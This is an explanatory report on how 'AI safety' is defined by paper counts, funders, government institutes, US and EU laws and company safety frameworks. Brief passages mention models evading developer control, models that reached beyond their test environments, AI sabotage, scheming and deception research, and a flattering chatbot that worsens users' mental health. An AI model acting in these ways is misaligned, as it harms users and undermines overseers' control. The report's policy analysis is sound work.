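| Count | Where it looked | Would the hiring study be AI safety? | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Research in English, 2019–2024 | Yes | About 56,000 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | No, it would be ethics | 2,874, plus 609 mixed |
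| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | No, it would be ethics and fairness | 2,328 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Five companies and six universities, 2020–March 2025 | Yes, if the software used generative AI | 1,178 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) | Two databases, to November 2023, plus citations | Only if it presented itself as safety work with wider lessons | 383 |

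Catastrophic risk can also fall outside the main analysis. CSET's 2022 *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* puts a "bonus cluster" on AI risks and futures in an appendix.

### What one search term can change

The LessWrong post sorts its 2,328 safety papers into 17 subfields, so it is possible to work out what happens when one of them drops out. Suppose a researcher treats five subfields as work on catastrophic risk:

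- tests for dangerous capabilities (55 papers)
- scheming and deception (34)
- control, or limiting the harm an uncooperative AI can do (9)
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave (5)
- biological risk (3)

That makes 106 papers, or 4.6 percent of the field. Here is what different choices would do to that share:

| Choice | Papers in the field | On catastrophic risk | Share |
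|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 17 subfields | 2,328 | 106 | 4.6% |
| Drop "interpretability" | 1,671 | 106 | 6.3% |
| Drop "dangerous capabilities" | 2,273 | 51 | 2.2% |
| Add "fairness," supposing it brings in 1,000 papers | 3,328 | 106 | 3.2% |
| Keep all 17, but count interpretability as catastrophic-risk work | 2,328 | 763 | 32.8% |

Removing "dangerous capabilities" from the search terms barely changes the number of papers counted as AI safety but halves the share that study catastrophic risk. Removing "interpretability," the study of how models work inside, cuts more than a quarter of the papers and raises that share. A real search would give less clear-cut results, because a paper on interpretability might still match another term, such as "alignment."

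The last row matters most because it doesn't change the search terms. Some people study a model's internals because they fear it will one day deceive its makers, and others because they want to explain a medical diagnosis, but their abstracts may look much the same. Depending on how the researcher classifies these papers, catastrophic risk makes up a twentieth or a third of the field.

### Few papers, or few papers called safety?

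People who cite these figures often treat three different claims as one: that few papers study some harms, that few papers labeled "AI safety" study them, and that the label is the reason few papers study them.

Some harms get few papers in the places the researchers searched. For example, a set of 1,770 papers had only five labels for psychosis and suicidal thoughts. But economists who study job losses usually publish in economics journals, and a company that tests whether its model could help build a weapon may keep the results private. A subject may also be too new to have many papers yet. The counts also don't measure how many papers a harm deserves.

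There is better evidence, at least for bias, that some harms get few papers under the safety label. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied one combined list of labels to both sets of papers in 2026, they still found that safety papers lacked methods for understanding and reducing bias. Other counts can't test this claim because they assign bias to ethics from the start. ETO's first analysis listed algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the notable topics in AI safety, so the claim is wrong under its definition. Bias therefore looks neglected under the catastrophic conception of the field described in the previous section, but well studied under the harm-reduction conception.

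None of the counts can show that the label "AI safety" causes some harms to get few papers. A researcher who studies bias may go to an ethics conference because her colleagues do, and might do the same work if the conference had another name. Missing data and commercial incentives could produce the same gaps. Some of the rapid growth in safety papers may also be relabeling, as with biodefense grants. For example, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause a model to make errors) was the largest subfield in the LessWrong count from 2020 to 2022, and the same experiment could appear under "security" one year and "safety" a few years later.

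In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the post's data had a link to one of the safety organizations or funders it tracked. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, although the post's method misses some links. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside those groups. The safety label may have drawn them to new problems, or they may have applied it to problems they were already studying. To find out, someone would have to follow the same authors over several years and check whether their experiments changed when "safety" began to appear in their abstracts.

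## How do funders and government institutes decide what counts as AI safety?

Any researcher can describe their work as AI safety, but a funder has to decide which applications to accept. The National Science Foundation, a major US government funder of university research, offered $20 million over two years in its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The call's examples of safety include "robustness, reliability amid uncertainty, resilience to tail-risks" (rare but severe events) and systems that stay reliable when people make mistakes.

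The National Science Foundation (NSF) took an approach close to the engineering conception. Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for their system, state their assumptions about its surroundings, and explain how they would test the result. NSF returned applications without review if they lacked any of these parts. It excluded projects that only made a system more accurate, as well as "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries."

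A team working on software that reads medical scans could use the funding to study how the software handles scans from an unfamiliar machine, but not scans that someone has altered to fool it.

The call gives no reason for this exclusion, but *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes a difference in method that may explain it. Safety engineers often estimate how frequently a fault will occur, which works when faults arise by chance. An attacker looks for the fault deliberately, so a failure that happens by accident once in a million times can happen every time if the attacker controls the system's inputs. A guarantee that depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings is therefore much weaker against someone who is trying to violate those assumptions.

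Another federal agency was already funding the excluded work. Qi and colleagues point out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a program on defending AI against attacks. A computer scientist who studied altered scans could apply there, so NSF's definition probably affected where she sent her proposal more than whether she could do the research.

### What NSF paid for

Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder of AI safety, recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF program, a quarter of the planned total. It classified the grant as work on potential risks from advanced AI. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an online announcement for safety researchers, describes a year of negotiation and calls Open Philanthropy's support essential.

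The National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* summarizes the eleven projects from the first round. Most deal with robots, vehicles, power grids or other automatic control. A Princeton team, for example, planned a system that would monitor self-driving cars and home robots and intervene when necessary. Two projects concern generative AI, and the summary of one, which is about checking what such programs produce, lists preventing bias and discrimination among its benefits. No summary focuses specifically on courts, hospitals or banks, although NSF had named criminal justice, healthcare and finance as suitable subjects.

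In a University of Virginia project with "adversarial" in its title, the team planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, and then to improve the software. This was acceptable because "adversarial" referred to a testing tool rather than a criminal.

A funder worried about advanced AI thus helped pay for research on cars and power grids. The evidence required of applicants may have mattered more than the list of topics. Control engineers have long proved that machines will stay within set limits, but nobody knew how to give a comparable guarantee for a chatbot. The rejected proposals would help test this explanation. They would show whether NSF's reviewers narrowed the scope by turning down many good applications on lending or sentencing, or whether applicants narrowed it themselves by submitting hardly any.

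### The largest private funder

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical research over five months and listed 21 research areas. The stated concern was that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people as a result. This concern mostly fits the catastrophic conception of AI safety, though many of the suggested experiments used current chatbots.

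Unlike NSF, Open Philanthropy included adversarial machine learning, which was its first group of topics. In this work, one team tries to make a model follow a rule reliably, and another looks for inputs that make it break the rule. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in inputs that might turn up in ordinary use, because its main reason for attacking the models was to learn what they might do without an attacker.

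Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and starred its favorites, such as experiments on whether a model pretends to share its trainers' aims. It put daggers next to areas that would face a higher bar, including conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI. A philosopher's proposal to argue that advanced AI would seek power therefore fit the definition but had a poor chance of being funded. None of the areas was fairness, privacy or unemployment. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with," and it expected to fund some proposals outside the list.

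Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports spending $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before. The letter partly credits its call for proposals, and the timing fits the idea that a published scope can draw people into a subject. But the letter also attributes the growth to better AI models, which had made safety experiments easier, and to a field that by early 2025 lacked money and people more than ideas. A shorter list of topics with the same budget might therefore have produced similar growth.

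The funder also influences the field through training. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student summer program that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). MATS has grown from five fellows in its first group to about 100 per group now, and it reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Alumni are likely to bring the program's view of what matters to later grant applications and hiring decisions, although nobody has measured how much.

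Open calls now seem to determine a smaller share of the spending. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This year's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, is four times the planned budget of the whole 2025 call. A researcher who reads only the published scopes would miss most of these decisions.

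### How much money is there, and for which harms?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It explains the increase mainly by the prospect of very powerful AI within a few years and by preparations for new donors, so the projected sixfold growth did not require a change in the definition of AI safety.

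The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates the spending of eleven private funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but they are often guesses, and some money appears twice when one funder gives to another. The totals leave out government grants and what AI companies spend on their own research. These are six of the larger funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it supports in this field |
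|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly large risks from advanced AI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | AI risk; it also has a fund for digital minds |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them |
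| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly existential risk, including ways to restrict AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research on AI safety |

The bulletin's $400 million figure for Coefficient is higher than the funder's own. By either figure, Coefficient provided about 70 percent of the 2025 total, so its staff's judgment has mattered more than any agreed definition of the field. That share will probably fall to a little over half in 2026.

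Newer funding may widen the scope of AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes AI's effects on young people in its program, which Open Philanthropy's 21 areas do not cover. Macroscopic's interest in the welfare of AI systems goes beyond even the harm-reduction conception, because it concerns harm *to* AI. But *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have long been in the field. Public attention to AI has not yet brought in many new donors with other priorities.

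Funders also support some research on AI harms without calling it AI safety. In June 2026, Coefficient invited proposals on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, with particular attention to poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) puts the budget at $10 million to $30 million. Coefficient could therefore fund a study of how AI might harm patients in Malawi without labelling it safety research. But this budget was at most about 3 percent of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety, security and field-building that year.

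### Britain's institute changes its name

The British government began with a broad definition. Its 2023 announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised research on "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Its more detailed plan, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), put both safety and security in scope. The government expected the first tests to cover dangerous capabilities, effects on society (including biased answers, privacy and discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

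On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would start a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. But Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change," and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

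Hogarth's account is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan. It may still describe the daily work fairly well, because the plan covers likely tests and doesn't show which ones staff carried out.

Critics doubted that only the emphasis had changed. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The AI Now Institute, an American research organization, objected to the new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). It saw the partnership as a turn toward using frontier AI in defense and national security, where the systems' own weaknesses could be dangerous.

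The Center for AI Policy feared that the institute would ignore systems that malfunction without anyone misusing them. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) partly addressed this concern in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them.

The institute's later choices support the letter. Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, a law firm's summary, lists six risk areas in the 2025 agenda. They include AI systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Here is how the 2023 plan compares with what came after the renaming:

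| Subject | 2023 plan | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and help with weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Only cybercrime in general | Yes, with a new team |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes, with much more grant money |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes, as "human influence" |
| Wider effects on the economy and society | Yes | Yes, as "societal resilience" |
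| Privacy | Yes | Not one of the six risk areas |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Explicitly not a focus |

### Following the British grants

Before the renaming, the institute had opened a program on "systemic AI safety." The AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* defines this as understanding and reducing the broader societal risks of using AI, beyond what individual models can do, which is close to structural harm. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gave deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks as examples. The program started with £4 million and was due to grow to £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

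Systemic safety seems to have continued as a subject under a new heading after the institute changed its name, with more attention to infrastructure. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most the original £4 million in total. It stresses financial markets, healthcare and transportation, whereas the earlier publicity stressed deepfakes and misinformation. The 2025 agenda describes societal resilience in terms of widely used AI interacting with "economic and societal structures," which is much like the old definition of systemic safety.

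Alignment received more funding. In 2025 the AI Security Institute and its partners opened the Alignment Project with a budget of over £15 million and grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025). By February 2026 the institute had chosen 60 projects, and new partners had raised the total to £27 million (AI Security Institute, 2026). That is more than three times the planned budget for systemic safety, though not all of it comes from the British government.

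The AI Security Institute's alignment team said in May 2025 that it worked on the risk that AI systems would pursue a harmful course by themselves, outside human control. The team described this as a risk to "safety and security." The word "security" doesn't obviously cover this problem, because no criminal or hostile state has to be involved, but the largest new grant program after the institute's renaming funded work on it.

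It is harder to tell whether the change ended any research on bias. Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change suggests the institute was doing little on bias by then, but a minister has reasons to promise both a new direction and continuity. A list of the institute's tests before and after February 2025 would be better evidence than either man's statement.

Kyle's letter assigned bias to other programs in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That was a reasonable division of labor until the prime minister broke up the department in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves the institute to the Cabinet Office and puts online safety and misinformation under the culture department, but does not mention algorithmic bias. Another body may well have taken over the subject. Still, when one body drops a harm because another covers it, a change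 to the second body can leave no one responsible for that harm.

Politics probably explains the new name. Labour announced it seven months after replacing the Conservatives, who had founded the institute. The timing also suited relations with Washington. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports that Britain and the United States both declined to sign an international AI declaration at a Paris summit that month, where US Vice President JD Vance put growth ahead of safety regulation. But the institute kept most of its subjects. Along with the new name, it did add work on crime and explicitly limit its work on bias, while the rise in alignment funding had little to do with the renaming.

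The American institute, the obvious one to compare it with, changed too, less than four months later.

### The American institute drops "safety"

The US AI Safety Institute, announced in 2023, never had a settled scope. Qi and colleagues recount that at a meeting of a federal advisory committee, some speakers worried about expanded definitions of AI safety, and others answered that achieving safety required a broad scope.

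Donald Trump returned to office the following January, and Axios reported in February that the institute might soon lose staff. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he worried that people would come to see AI safety as a dispute over censorship, when it also included keeping nuclear secrets out of models. But he thought earlier efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway," so new labels might not make much difference to regulation.

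In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks it should concentrate on. That list was much narrower than the "full spectrum" Harris had called for.

CAISI continued its testing, and on May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's instructions under the administration's AI plan.

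These agreements are designed for national security. Officials from several agencies can take part, and some tests can take place on classified systems. Companies may hand over versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed. Testing these versions is a sensible way to learn what a determined attacker might get out of a model, since attackers often find ways around safeguards. It reveals much less about how the finished product behaves, such as whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men or encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it. A center that wanted to study those harms would need the version people use, and probably records of their conversations.

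The change of government is the best explanation for both the new name and the new instructions. Both came from the same administration within months, and the renegotiated agreements show that the instructions affected the center's dealings with companies. It is less clear how far the testing changed. CAISI kept the earlier institute's basic method of examining companies' models before release, and cyber and weapons risks fall within almost any definition of AI safety. Harris had promised in a speech to pay attention to many other harms, but that is poor evidence that anyone had begun testing for them.

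## Which AI harms do laws and company safety policies cover?

A legislature that wants to fine companies has to write down which harms the law covers, whereas a minister can change an institute's scope in a press release. California and New York have both done so for frontier models. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027.

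The European Union's AI Act is also binding. Developers of general-purpose models can meet some of its duties by following a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025. Independent experts spent nine months drafting the code's safety chapter.

The United States has no comparable federal law. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). On September 29, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the accord.

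### Five definitions side by side

| Rule | Harms named | Thresholds | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and some serious crimes by an unsupervised model; a model evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident; a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of such models, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
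| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same, for models developed or operating in New York; academic research is exempt | Similar, but incident reports are due within 72 hours, and large developers must register |
| EU code | Always the four weapon types, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation; also other risks to health, safety, rights and society | No casualty count; the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and able to spread widely | Developers that sign the code; the Act's own duties bind the others | Assess each risk and reduce it to an acceptable level; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
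| June 2026 order | Advanced hacking ability | A classified test | Developers that volunteer | Give the government access up to 30 days before other partners |
| September 2026 accord | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; unintended hacking | None | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |

The two state laws match because New York copied California's. New York's original version, passed in June 2025, defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and adopted California's definition of "catastrophic risk." The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) calls the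 scopes of the two laws identical, apart from a few qualifiers New York added.

California legislators also changed their definition. An early version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but legislators lowered the number to 50. The law now covers the risk of a chemical attack that seriously injures 70 people, though the change did not add any new kinds of harm.

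European drafters also "seesawed" over the meaning of systemic risk, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which writes that early drafts listed violations of fundamental rights among the identified risks. Under the final code, CSET explains, companies must always assess four risks and are expected to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. A company that signs the code must therefore test whether its model could help with a cyberattack, but it has some discretion over whether discrimination is a systemic risk of that model.

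Recent events seem to have determined which harms the two federal documents name. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces the June order to an April announcement that Anthropic's Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord's clause on unintended hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

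The order's threshold is hard for outsiders to discuss because it is classified. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to release it. The government also has other powers over these models. In June, without needing a definition of AI safety, it applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. The Center for American Progress says this forced the company to withdraw them from public access.

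Nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding." *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### A chatbot that harms people one at a time

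Suppose a popular chatbot tends to agree with whatever users tell it. Over a year, several thousand people with depression or delusions get worse, and 200 of them are hospitalized after harming themselves. The developer is large, and its model is above the training threshold.

The 200 injuries exceed SB 53's threshold of 50, but the law requires them to arise from a single incident. These people were injured at different times after separate conversations, and the law does not provide for adding their injuries together.

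The injuries also have to involve one of the listed kinds of conduct. The chatbot did not help anyone build a weapon, attack a computer network or evade its developer's control. The closest category is crimes, but it includes only murder, assault, extortion and theft. Encouraging a suicide is a separate crime in California and isn't on that list.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later acknowledged that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. A lawyer could argue that a bad update is a single incident, because one decision affects every user at once. But the harm would still not involve any of the listed conduct, so removing the words "single incident" would not be enough to cover this case.

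SB 53's reporting rule is slightly broader than its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer must report any "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The law doesn't define the term. If the chatbot had ignored its developer's instructions and described a method of suicide to someone who then died, the family's lawyer might argue that this was a loss of control. The company would probably answer that a safeguard had failed and that it could still correct or switch off the model.

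The EU code comes much closer to covering the case. It mentions public mental health among the subjects companies should consider when looking for systemic risks. Its reporting rules apply to serious harm to one person's mental or physical health. A company that reasonably suspects its model contributed to a death has 10 days to report it, or 15 days for other serious harm to health.

Even so, the company might avoid assessing the risk in advance. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and an older, weaker chatbot can flatter a depressed person too. But under the code, a model's reach is a reason to consider a risk systemic, and the flattery led to 200 hospital stays because the chatbot reached so many people. Harmful manipulation, which every signatory has to assess, is also a poor fit because it mainly concerns the strategic use of AI to influence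 large groups or powerful people, and nobody in this case was trying to influence anyone.

The June order does not apply to chatbots that harm their users, because it measures only hacking ability. The accord is vaguer and might apply. Its controls cover the "alignment" of models around "areas like" cybersecurity, and a chatbot that harms its users against its maker's wishes is arguably misaligned. An auditor could investigate such harm, but the company has not promised that one will.

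### Which laws do cover the chatbot?

Several states have laws written for harms like this one. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that some states are considering bills on frontier models, while others focus on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

California passed a companion chatbot law, SB 243, within weeks of SB 53. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law that requires a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm, and Illinois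 has banned the use of AI to provide therapy.

Unlike SB 53, these laws have no casualty threshold and apply regardless of the computing power used to train the model or the company's revenue. A startup with 10 employees that builds a virtual girlfriend on someone else's model is subject to California's companion law but not to SB 53.

These rules still leave gaps. SB 243 excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so the maker of a general assistant might argue that the law doesn't apply. Suppose a 40-year-old man talks to a chatbot every night for a year, stops seeing his friends and becomes seriously depressed, but never mentions suicide. The operator could follow every rule about suicide and breaks for minors without doing anything to help him.

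He would have to rely on ordinary law, such as a negligence or product liability suit. The RAISE Act doesn't let individuals sue under the act itself, but it leaves such claims alone by preserving duties under other laws. How well these suits will work is uncertain. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors it was unclear which laws might apply to chatbot harms. Duball also notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and in 2025 it began an inquiry into companion chatbots.

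### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added manipulation

The largest developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, describes how the company tests for them, and sets the capability levels that require additional safeguards.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons and models that act autonomously. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion but kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

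OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The chatbot in our case would not meet the criteria either, because its 200 injuries are too few, the harm builds up over months, and the company can withdraw a bad update within days. It is reasonable to give lower priority to harms that a company can stop quickly, but withdrawing an update does not help people who have already been harmed.

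Google DeepMind did the opposite, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, over the course of their conversations with the model, causing severe, large-scale harm. The reference to conversations fits our chatbot better than anything on OpenAI's list, but the category is about misuse, and our chatbot caused harm without anyone misusing it.

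The EU code may explain part of the difference. OpenAI dropped persuasion three months before the final code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory subjects, and Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after. Google DeepMind credited its own research, so the timing doesn't prove that the code caused the change. At least one developer's framework from November 2025 uses exactly the code's four categories as its main risks, which also suggests that the code has had some influence. OpenAI and Google both signed the code, so OpenAI has to assess manipulation for European regulators even though it removed persuasion from its own framework.

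The versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025 set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. Anthropic had considered persuasion but decided that people did not yet understand it well enough to make commitments about it. The February 2026 rewrite gave more attention to sabotage by AI models, which also has little to do with a user's state of mind.

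Companies do study mental health outside these frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves it out, but in October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

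Including a risk in a developer's published safety framework now has legal consequences. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one. A company can change an internal test that isn't in its framework, such as one for emotional reliance, whenever it likes. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks short, since the state might be able to enforce promises that the law didn't require.

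Laws and company policies have influenced each other. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. The law partly codified that practice, so it cannot be the original reason these companies test for weapons and hacking, but it does make those tests harder to abandon.

### Harms outside most frontier rules

The state definitions of catastrophic risk, the June order and the accord leave out discrimination, but probably more laws deal specifically with it than with any other AI harm. American civil rights laws on employment, housing and lending apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips says that most state AI laws and bills focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in focusing on catastrophe. The EU's AI Act has separate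 rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. But according to Pillsbury, another law firm, xAI has sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department has intervened in the case. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

The law on surveillance is patchier. The AI Act prohibits some practices, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, and restricts live facial recognition by the police. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude risks from lawful federal government activity. If an agency lawfully bought location records and used a frontier model to work out who had attended a protest,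 neither law would apply.

No law requires an AI developer to assess or reduce the risk of job loss, unless the developer decides that job loss counts as a risk under the EU code, which mentions economic security. American employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whatever the cause, and New York asks employers filing a notice whether automation contributed. Unemployment insurance helps some workers after they lose their jobs. These rules apply to employers, so a developer whose software replaces 50,000 clerks at 2,000 firms has no duties under them.

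Concentration of power is the least covered of the four harms. Antitrust law can stop a company from abusing a monopoly, but it deals with markets and would not apply to an official who used obedient AI systems to replace thousands of civil servants who might have refused illegal orders. Ordinary criminal and constitutional law would apply to an attempted coup, though there might be no one left able to enforce it. The state frontier laws address models that escape human control, whereas in this case the model would be doing what its user wanted. The EU code mentions concentration of power among the risks companies should consider, but again not among the four risks they must always assess.

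### Why did the drafters choose narrow definitions?

The usual reason for limiting which harms a law covers is that a duty has to be specific enough to enforce. A developer can't comply with an order to prevent all harm from AI, and a court couldn't easily decide when to fine it. SB 53 explicitly applies the same reasoning to which developers it covers. It calls for California's Department of Technology to recommend definitions that are simple to use, that outsiders can check, and that let developers find out before training whether the law applies to them. Revenue meets these criteria well. Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify, but the developer knows the number.

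In SB 53's findings, legislators also aimed to track risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged that less advanced models may become dangerous too, and that California may then need another law.

Enforceability explains why the definitions are precise better than it explains which harms they include. The companion chatbot laws are at least as easy to enforce as SB 53, because an investigator can check whether an operator has a procedure for users who mention suicide without proving that the chatbot caused anyone's depression. Most of SB 53's duties are also procedural, requiring a company to publish a plan and follow it. The legislature could have required a plan on emotional dependence as well.

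A stronger argument for keeping the subjects apart is that they concern different companies. A law about weapons and loss of control can reasonably cover only the few developers with the most capable models, but a companion app built on a cheap model can harm a teenager. California dealt with this by passing two laws with different scopes in the same season. A state that passed only the law about weapons and loss of control would have no specific rule for companion chatbots.

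California's Department of Technology must make recommendations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It has to consider whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but the law does not require it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk."

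## Is a broad or a narrow definition of AI safety better?

Nobody has the authority to fix the scope of a research field, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think researchers and officials should still settle on the harm-reduction conception of AI safety, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Their method, which philosophers call conceptual engineering, is to ask what a term ought to mean, given what people need it for, rather than what people currently mean by it.

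In their view, a definition of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and it should help to reduce harm from AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. The harm-reduction conception explains what typical AI safety projects have in common.
2. Any narrower definition arbitrarily leaves out some of those projects, and any broader one adds projects that have no clear connection to the rest.
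3. A research community that tried to reduce harm of every kind would prevent more of it than one limited to catastrophes or to engineering methods.

If all three are true, the harm-reduction conception serves both purposes better than its rivals.

### Does harm unite the field?

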